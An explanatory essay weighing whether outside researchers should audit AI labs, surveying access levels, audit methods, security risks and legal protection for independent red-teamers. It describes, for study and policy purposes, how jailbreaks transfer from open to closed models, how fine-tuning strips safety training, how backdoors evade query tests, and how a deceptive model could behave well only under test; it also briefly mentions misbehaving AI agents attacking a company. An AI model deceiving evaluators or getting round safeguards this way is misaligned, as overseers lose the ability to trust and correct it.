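# The case that outside alignment researchers should audit AI labs

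## The argument for outside scrutiny and the rival views

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it happens inside AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside researchers do the rest, at universities, at nonprofits or alone. Nardo's list of them in *Model access for third-parties* (2026) includes groups that assess the dangers of current models (METR, Apollo), groups that forecast AI progress (Epoch), groups that develop safety techniques for labs to adopt (Redwood, FAR.AI), academics and theorists. People disagree about how outside researchers should divide their time between checking the labs and doing their own research.

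An external audit is a structured check, by people outside the lab, of a model or of the lab's safety practices and claims. A lab can run the same tests on itself, but then it picks the tests and decides what to publish. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that developers did most of the testing of proprietary and unreleased systems in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively. An external auditor without a legal right to access sees only what the lab agrees to show, whereas a government inspector can have that right and can penalize a lab that refuses.

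How much an auditor can learn depends on access. Black-box access only lets the auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations and gradients (values computed while the model runs or learns), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the lab made the model and how people use it, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

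### The argument

The case for putting outsiders to work as checkers rests on four premises:

1. Labs have an interest in favorable findings about their own models.
2. Labs know far more about those models than the public does.
3. Outsiders are better placed to check the labs than to match their research.
4. Checking changes what labs do.

*Introducing Transluce*, from the founders of a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, argues that labs cannot be the main judges of their own safety because their commercial priorities create a conflict of interest. This conflict can exist even if everyone at a lab is honest. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues as terrified of what they are building and anxious to do right. He argues that every lab nonetheless underinvests in safety because falling behind would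 do it too much harm.

Benton writes that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, suggested to 80,000 Hours in 2025 that testing a model before its public release might even do harm if it delays the release. Outside experts would then have to wait longer to examine the model and raise an alarm, while the lab's staff may already be using it.

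The support for the premise that checking changes behavior is mostly analogy. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay from Transluce, points to methane. Oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts until satellites could attribute leaks to particular operators, who now repair major ones within days. The essay also notes that labs compete for the top of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and advertise their places on it. Methane is the closer parallel to auditing because operators responded to unflattering measurements. But the methane case also involved a legal standard for fuel imports into the European Union, so it is hard to say how much measurement would have achieved by itself.

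The remaining premise is that outside researchers are better at checking the labs' work than at competing with them. This premise has the least direct evidence, and the most ambitious version of the argument depends on it.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim, that some outsiders should audit labs, requires only the conflict of interest, the knowledge gap and some effect on the labs' conduct. The strong claim is that auditing is outsiders' main value. For that to be true, most of the people concerned would also have to do more good by becoming one more auditor than by becoming one more researcher. A mathematician with a theory of how networks learn might make a poor auditor, even if the labs badly need auditing.

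Many people hold the weak claim, including Casper and colleagues, who also argue for deeper access. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue for protecting people who test without an invitation. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* calls for experts without conflicts of interest to review both a lab's account of its risks and anything the lab redacts from it. None of these proposals identifies the main purpose of outsiders as a group.

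Stephen Casper, the 2024 audit paper's first author and an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, seems a likelier source for the strong claim. In a March 2025 essay, he argued that AI safety is a permanent institutional struggle that no technical fix will end. But the core priorities he set for the field were government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness. Auditing falls under one of these, and he was addressing the whole field, including insiders.

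By June 2026 Casper had gone further, telling the podcast host Liron Shapira that he would like to halt research on making superintelligent systems do what their creators want. One of his reasons resembles Jevons paradox, the observation that a more efficient engine can raise total coal use because people run it more. Casper thinks better alignment could similarly make powerful systems seem more attractive to deploy, and total risk could rise. He still wanted research on safeguards and on tools for holding developers accountable, and said about half of his own work was governance.

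*Building technology to drive AI governance* comes closest to making the strong claim. It tells technically skilled people that building technology for governance is "currently the most leveraged thing you can do", ahead of both alignment work that ignores governance and policy work without technical solutions. But the technology is largely for measurement and cheaper oversight, and a person could build it without auditing a lab. There is no known first-hand statement of the strong claim, so it is safer to treat it as a conclusion these arguments lead to than as a position any of these writers has taken.

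### Evidence before verification

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a job for outside checkers that differs from the usual picture of an audit. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026, after a run of incidents with misbehaving AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and people were discussing whether outsiders could verify promises to slow down or evaluate safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Cotra thinks these roles are valuable but that the discussion has the order wrong.

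A claim can be verified only if it is precise enough to be true or false. She finds the labs' claims about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction, too high-level and imprecise to verify, and no lab's public claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Labs report benchmark scores, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to game the benchmark. No one can confidently say how large the risk could be even months ahead, because no one knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce something far more powerful.

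Cotra's long-term goal is a set of shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and across borders. People can't discuss standards without a common understanding of how large the risk is now, what labs are doing about it and how well that works. Evidence on these questions is scarce, so outsiders should help produce it. They would form hypotheses about risk and devise ways to test them, as scientists do, and then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgment.

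Cotra expects three benefits from publication. First, labs would learn enough about each other's methods to try them on their own systems. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share such details in private, and attempts to do so have gone badly. Second, scientists outside the industry could join the argument over standards. They stand to lose from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed than lab employees do, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Third, everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to hire a friendly one. Cotra concedes that limited staff time and the labs' trade secrets rule out full transparency. METR's own report on an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

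If Cotra is right, auditing and research are less distinct than the strong claim assumes, because the most useful auditor would be doing research on the labs. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, which credits Cotra and Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind it, separates generating facts from analyzing evidence and says the two jobs probably call for different skills. Cotra and Barnes work at METR, Benton was about to join it, and Transluce builds measurement tools. Their recommendations deserve some discount because each of them recommends roughly what their own organization does, which is a milder form of the conflict of interest that the argument attributes to the labs.

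### The rivals

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, argued in reply to Casper's essay that outside scrutiny can complement the labs' research. He compared alignment to the containment methods of high-security biology laboratories. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses under weaker precautions than they should, but that doesn't mean inventing the stronger ones was a waste. In his view, one group should invent good precautions and make them cheap while another presses people to use them. The point is strong when applied to auditing, because an auditor can check a lab against best practice only if somebody has discovered what best practice is. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) likewise starts from outsiders' need for access to do safety research.

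Casper answered that he objects only to the share of attention alignment solutions get, not to the solutions themselves, and that the field is more likely than not already good enough at alignment. Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align than present ones, and most of their disagreement about priorities follows from this difference.

**Pursuing agendas the labs neglect.** In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) grants that people inside labs have vastly more information and resources, but he still wants those who prioritize safety to leave. He argues that safety work at a lab sometimes conflicts with the lab's main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that it is not slowing a dangerous race enough. His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany committed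 more than $200 million in October 2026. Bengio accepts much of what the case for auditing says about the labs, but he wants a different kind of AI system, which an audit of the systems labs chose to build cannot supply.

Nardo thinks outsiders need the labs' strongest models mainly as labor for their research. Outsiders may soon have billions of dollars to spend on AI work, but public models will probably trail internal ones by three to six months. That lag matters more each year when progress is accelerating. In one projection that Nardo adapts, the best internal model in February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older speeds it up perhaps 9-fold. Nardo says these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders, whose work tends to benefit less from AI, but still suggests that closing the gap might be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside staff.

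Access to models bears directly on the comparative premise. If outsiders fall behind in research because they lack the models, access would fix part of the problem, and the advice to become auditors would apply to a world in which labs withhold it. One commenter on the post distinguished using a model from studying it, which requires fine-tuning the model and seeing its internals. The commenter rated access for study about as important as access for use.

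Some would leave oversight to governments, which can compel disclosure and stop a release, whereas a private auditor needs the lab's consent. Another commenter on Nardo's post described the current arrangement as "relying solely on [the labs'] goodwill". Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an open letter that asks for such a regulator and for AI breaches to be made public. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluation lets labs carry on until somebody else shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the labs should have to prove that it is safe.

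The objection about the burden of proof seems right about voluntary audits, and a lab could even use a clean result to justify continuing. But among those who favor outside checks, Bengio doubts that adequate regulation will arrive in time, and Benton doubts that voters and politicians will demand restraint while they cannot see what the labs are doing. Public evidence may have to come before regulators gain legal powers, in which case auditors would be doing some of the groundwork for regulation.

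### What automated researchers change

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) complicates the comparative premise. It describes AI agents built to do alignment research. The work came from Anthropic and its fellows program, with a co-author at UC Berkeley. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

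Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score. For each of three to five benchmarks the score was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. The rules forbade copying behavior from a stronger model or training on benchmark data, and disqualified any method that significantly damaged general ability.

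The best methods improved results on all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each given up to eight hours, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

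Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers got one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored tries, which inflates it. Even so, an outsider who plans to devise a training fix for a failure that already has good benchmarks should probably reconsider. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human participants $150 an hour.

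These results compare machines with people, not labs with outsiders, and the code and benchmarks are public. A university group could afford to run five agents for the full 48 hours, which at the quoted rate would cost just under $1,000 in model fees, plus the GPUs. One experiment does favor insiders, because only Anthropic had the model it used, an early, partly trained version of Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on that version for about 60 hours and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

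The agents also needed a benchmark to optimize against. Chen and colleagues envision people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. Failures that nobody has noticed yet have no benchmark, and finding them is work for outsiders of the kind Cotra describes. Auditing can be automated too, and the study used an automated auditing tool, Petri, to test its own results, but an automated auditor inside a lab is not independent of that lab.

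Independent review may matter most where results are hard to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could look compelling and still contain critical errors that both people and agents miss, leaving a lab confident in a system it has failed to align. A lab that relies on such research would have good reason to want reviewers with no stake in the answer. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would catch errors that the lab's own staff had missed.

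## How much access an audit needs

An outsider can catch an error that a lab's own staff missed only if the lab grants the access needed to find it. As of January 2024, every voluntary external audit of a leading model that Casper and colleagues knew of had relied on black-box access, with limited documentation at most. Their paper reviews the techniques an auditor might use and identifies the kind of access each one needs.

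Two kinds of access fall between black-box and full white-box access. Grey-box access gives the auditor a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any computation on the internals through an interface, but not copy the weights.

| What the auditor does | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Runs test questions, writes attacks by hand, or searches for attacks by trial and error | Black-box |
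| Tries attacks developed on a different model | Black-box |
| Uses output probabilities to guide a search for attacks | Grey-box |
| Uses gradients to guide a search for attacks | De facto white-box |
| Disturbs the model's internal states directly | De facto white-box |
| Studies the mechanisms inside the model | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tunes the model | De facto white-box |
| Copies the weights | White-box |
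| Examines training data, source code or development methods | Outside-the-box |
| Designs tests to fill gaps in the lab's own | Outside-the-box |

So an auditor could do almost everything on the list without the weights leaving the lab. Outside-the-box access can't be ranked with the other kinds, because someone with a complete copy of a model may still not know what data it was trained on.

### What queries leave open

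Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 independent test queries and sees no failures. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000

At a rate of 3 failures in 10,000 uses, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. To lower the upper bound to one failure in a billion uses, the auditor would need about three billion queries without a failure.

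Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are not 10,000 independent tests, and people who want a model to misbehave don't send it typical queries. A backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, could cause a failure every time the trigger appears and never show up in the test. More generally, Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

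It is also hard for an auditor who can only query a model to say what they have tested. A refusal might come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, and the auditor can't study them separately. A lab that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their decisions. Researchers who test closed models without an invitation, whom Longpre and colleagues want to protect, have little beyond queries to work with.

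### What a model's internals add

A gradient can measure how much a model's output would shift if each part of its input shifted slightly. An auditor looking for inputs that make the model fail can use the gradient to search with less guesswork. This works best on images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts and words can't. Researchers have had to develop approximations for language models, and some black-box methods remain competitive there.

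Black-box and gradient methods find different failures. Many black-box methods produce attacks in ordinary language, while gradient methods can find text that looks like gibberish and that no human tester would think to try. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient attacks on openly available models and then worked on the closed ones. Attackers can transfer attacks this way too, so withholding a model's gradients from auditors doesn't protect it from gradient attacks.

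An auditor can also disturb the model's internal states directly. This makes some failures easier to provoke, because the internal states represent concepts more abstractly than the input text does. If the model still behaves well, the auditor can be more confident about its worst-case behavior, but research on these methods was still at an early stage in 2024.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get from queries. The paper's example is sycophancy, where an auditor worries that a model will answer differently once a user has revealed that they are conservative or liberal. With queries, the auditor can compare answers across many conversations, but the model might still answer differently in an untried one. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a classifier, a small program that predicts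 from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't do this accurately, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way, because the model seems to lack the information it would need to tailor its answers.

A failed search shows only that the classifiers the auditor tried didn't find the information. It might be in a part of the model that nobody examined, or in a form too complicated for the classifiers to detect. The test conversations might also have missed some of the ways real users reveal their politics.

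A successful search is also ambiguous, because a model may register a user's politics without that ever affecting its answers. The search seems more likely to succeed than fail, since a competent language model can usually repeat what a user has just said about themselves. The example therefore illustrates what a clean result would be worth, but current models would probably not produce one. To learn whether the model uses the information, the auditor would have to alter it inside the model and see whether the answers change. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to analyze a large model thoroughly.

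An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find out what it could do if somebody stole it, or if the lab let customers fine-tune it. A refusal alone doesn't show whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only been trained to refuse. Labs train models to suppress harmful abilities, but the abilities often survive. In several studies the paper cites, researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples.

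### What development records add

Some problems are easier to find in a lab's records than in its model. If a lab trained its model on the judgments of an unrepresentative group, an auditor who knows this can look for the biases that group would pass on. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that earlier users of the data had overlooked. An auditor who has the lab's own test results can avoid repeating its work. Internal documents can also show how the lab responded when its tests found a problem, which an auditor could not learn from the model itself.

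Records also save time. Fine-tuning a large model properly requires settings that a lab may have spent weeks or months finding, and an auditor without them has to start again. Help from the lab's engineers can matter for the same reason. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic's reflection on an early audit by METR. Anthropic said it realized only after seeing the final report that it could have helped METR find more concerning behavior if it had known more about METR's approach. But an auditor who relies on the lab's engineers gives the lab a way to influence the result.

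### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager approached the question from the other side, by asking what access researchers had used and what they had gone without. They were interested in structured access, which means controlled access to a model, usually through an interface, that allows study but prevents copying or misuse. They sorted access into five categories:

- **Sampling:** querying the model, possibly with a view of the probabilities behind its outputs.
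- **Fine-tuning:** with or without control over the training objective.
- **Inspecting:** viewing weights, activations or gradients.
- **Modifying:** changing the internals, for example switching off one part to see what it contributes.
- **Meta:** information about the training data and design, earlier snapshots of the model, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

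One review covered 66 AI safety papers. Thirty were papers from 2020 or later by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the other 36 cited papers in that group. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied models that the researchers could access internally. Only 1 of the 18 academic papers did so, while 10 used open models and 5 used an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's software query a closed model automatically. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone.

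The sample leans toward the labs because of how Bucknall and Trager built it, and a review of published work leaves out abandoned projects. Their interviews with 12 researchers partly fill this gap. Seven, all academics, said access largely determined which projects they pursued. Eight complained that APIs came with too little information about the models behind them. Outside the interviews, one researcher had published explanations for a model's odd behavior that assumed its developer had trained it with human feedback, and later learned that the developer hadn't.

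Bucknall and Trager recommended that labs build a research API. Researchers could use it to get more information about the models, see output probabilities, control how the model picks its words, and fine-tune it. They would also have access to families of related models and to old versions, so that others could repeat an experiment. Bucknall and Trager left out inspecting and modifying internals because they considered this access sensitive and the methods that used it immature. Interviewees agreed that interpretability could one day be very valuable for evaluating models but disagreed about whether that would happen. One compared it to neuroscience, which in their view had barely advanced in 30 years toward explaining how the brain works.

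Bucknall and Trager also found that basic sampling, preferably with fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations of the time. Bucknall also coauthored the paper whose title calls black-box access insufficient. The two claims are compatible because sampling could be enough for the evaluations being run and still miss problems that evaluators could have found with more access. Evaluators mostly tested behavior, which requires only inputs and outputs. But they may have concentrated on behavior because that was all the labs let them see, so the finding is weak evidence that sampling was enough to uncover the dangers that mattered. Bucknall and Trager themselves expected that sampling might not be enough for later models. Apollo Research (2026) gives a reason to think it no longer is, since a deceptive model that can tell a test from real use could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

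### Arguments against relying on deeper access

In 2021, Google argued for less access while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The claim has some merit, because the code behind a neural network reveals little about how the trained model will behave, which depends on the weights. But that is a reason to let auditors study the weights, and an auditor who gets the source code can still query the model.

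Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur made a more careful case for black-box access in 2024. They concluded that auditors should have at least this much access, because it balances concerns about trade secrets and privacy against the need for efficient, standardized audits, and they proposed a framework for deciding how much more to grant. Their conclusion is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that closer scrutiny needs deeper access. The risk is that the minimum becomes the norm. Casper and colleagues thought the early black-box audits could set a precedent, and that a poor audit can do harm if it leads regulators or the public to trust a system on false grounds.

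By September 2026 the leading labs had promised outside evaluators much more access, and doubts arose about whether access was enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. An auditor who has a model's weights but only runs a standard list of questions learns no more than one without the weights. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that placing evaluators inside labs may achieve little if they have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

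Casper and colleagues had already conceded that deep access is necessary but not sufficient. An audit can also fail because its scope is too narrow, its funding too small or its tools too crude. Disclosure is the practical remedy for readers. The paper's first conclusion is that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls on evaluators to disclose both.

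### The security objection

A lab's best reason for refusing deep access is the real risk that its model or secrets will leak. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximate its weights without much difficulty. Even knowing a model's size could give competitors a target. An evaluator who fine-tunes away a model's safeguards creates a dangerous version of it, and a record of what works against the safeguards would help an attacker.

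Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections. The main technical one is an interface that gives auditors de facto white-box access while the weights stay on the lab's servers. In one variant, auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and submit them to run on the real system. Withholding the weights doesn't guarantee safety, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the model from certain combinations of weights and activations. Sharing a small subset of the weights, however, would probably do little harm. Someone would therefore have to rule on disputed requests. Casper and colleagues consider how to design a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface an open research problem.

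The physical option is to bring auditors to the lab. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. The legal protections are largely modeled on those in finance, where auditors sign confidentiality terms, follow common standards and face rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors might leak less than employees do, because labs regularly recruit each other's researchers. But they admit it is unclear whether labs could, without outside legal structures, motivate auditors to follow the rules as well as employees do.

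Bucknall and Trager would add tiers of access, giving the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers and only as far as a project requires. A board independent of the lab's own research could decide who gets what access. They acknowledge that someone would have to decide what counts as research and how to choose researchers fairly.

A later attempt to organize all this came from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense and security think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, with support from Google. They list seven risks:

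- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

The framework's matrix rates how severe each risk is for each type of access, so a lab can match its precautions to the access it gives the evaluator. This is more useful than treating "access" as a single danger, since reading a model's outputs and rewriting its weights pose very different risks. The framework also assigns each precaution to the lab, the evaluator or both. But the severity ratings are indicative judgments from workshops, not measurements of how often evaluators leak.

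Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an API key for public models in March and used it to consume a substantial amount of credits. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that nobody noticed for weeks and that METR wasn't paying for the usage. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

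In RUSI's terms, these incidents look like a compromised credential and an accidental exposure. The stolen key opened only models that the public could already use, and neither incident shows that auditors leak labs' secrets. Still, an organization that overlooked one stolen key for weeks might have overlooked a more valuable one. The incidents are a better argument for keeping sensitive material on the lab's systems than for keeping auditors out. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside a lab can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls.

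### Access levels for the European Code

Labs that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what evaluators should get under each standard. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes an access level for each standard, with each level including everything in the one before.

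| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over sampling | Detailed methods behind the lab's own tests | State of the art |
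| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, the safety filters themselves | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More innovative |

AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation. Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Evaluators have had much less time in practice. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

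Charnock and colleagues argue that access, information and time mostly can't replace one another. Even an evaluator with the full training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries, and extensive documentation is of little use to someone with five days to read it. They think labs can provide AL2 now, because labs have offered most of its elements at some point and existing safeguards can handle the remaining risk. AL3 was still experimental. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence that it helps evaluators find more comes from open models.

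The labels for access can mislead. AL1 counts as black-box access but gives auditors far more than an ordinary customer gets, because auditors can turn off the filters. Charnock and colleagues call ordinary fine-tuning grey-box, but Casper and colleagues had earlier classed it as de facto white-box access. If an audit report describes the access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell whether it included fine-tuning.

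The levels also have a weakness that comes from the Code, which defines best practice as what model providers already accept. A lab could meet that standard while offering evaluators little access, if its competitors offer just as little. Charnock and colleagues caution that their levels rest on public information, that the Code is open to interpretation, and that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance. They designed the levels for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, so the levels are a poor fit for the employee-like access to a lab that a METR team had begun to receive by the time of Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

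## Protection for researchers who test without an invitation

The access levels proposed for the European Code are for evaluators whom a lab has agreed to work with. Other researchers open an ordinary account and test a model that is already on the market. The lab doesn't choose these researchers or their questions, so it has less influence over what they find. But they usually have only black-box access, and the lab's rules often forbid their tests.

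### What a researcher risks

A lab's usage policy lists what customers may not ask its models to produce, and it generally covers much more than illegal content. A customer who breaks it also breaks the terms of service, the contract that comes with the account. This is a problem for safety researchers, because the obvious way to test whether a model will write malware is to ask it for malware. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study that tried jailbreaks in 13 "forbidden scenarios", including fraud, hate speech and physical harm, which the researchers took from OpenAI's usage policy.

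A lab that objects to the testing can close the researcher's account, which may also end other projects that depend on it. The lab could also sue under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers accessing a company's computers without authorization or beyond what the company authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting around a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as software.

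*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that the legal risk is real. Security researchers have faced action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act hampered them enough that they asked for an exemption. In the nearest example from AI, OpenAI alleged that the *New York Times*'s research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking when it tried to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed. OpenAI was defending itself in an existing suit, so this is weak evidence that a lab would sue an academic. It seems much more likely that a lab would close the academic's account.

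### The evidence from 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies.

| Company | Protection for researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Says why it blocked a request | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, later widened to some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
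| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows adversarial testing, on conditions | No | No | No |

"Security research" here means looking for traditional flaws, such as a way into somebody else's account. Jailbreaks and hateful output mostly fell outside it. Cohere did allow deliberate attacks on its model if the tester immediately reported any output that broke the rules and used it only to document the attack.

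Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended over public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. The public case is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of their paper, who reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund. Without refunds, the cost of such suspensions soon reaches hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

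Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause doesn't mention research, but someone who sets out to show that a model copies protected images could hardly claim to have infringed unknowingly.

The rest of the evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Participants described researchers who studied milder problems than they could have, waited for others to go first, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone who decided against such work. The terms may have deterred those people most, in which case the conversations understate the problem. But the conversations can't show how many studies the terms prevented, and the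 people reporting them were promoting a proposal.

Researchers also seem to consider companies' rules when choosing which models to test. Most of the work was on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and test without risking an account ban, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. If so, the strictest companies may get the least outside scrutiny.

### The two commitments

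A safe harbor is a commitment not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues ask companies to offer both legal and technical safe harbors that cover any behavior the usage policy forbids.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that interfered with the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

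The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, even research against its own interests. It would also run an access program with independent review, hear appeals against suspensions, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

In return, researchers would promise to test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or search through other people's data. If they came across such data, they would have to stop, report it, and delete their copies.

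In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies give up this discretion. Otherwise, the company embarrassed by a finding decides whether the researcher deserves protection, and the researcher may not learn the decision until after publication.

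One proposal for managing account access is to let trusted third parties decide who gets it. Universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares AI resources with researchers, could approve people in advance. Each organization would have its own keys to the model and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could pick only a few partners or exclude its critics.

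A company that wanted to keep control of access could offer an appeal process instead. Researchers would register their names, sensitive topics and timeline beforehand. If the company flagged an account, it would check the activity against the registration, and ideally an independent reviewer would hear any appeal within a fixed time, such as 30 days. But one suggested criterion is affiliation with a recognized research institution. Southen, whose suspension is the only one the paper describes in detail, is an artist and might well not meet it.

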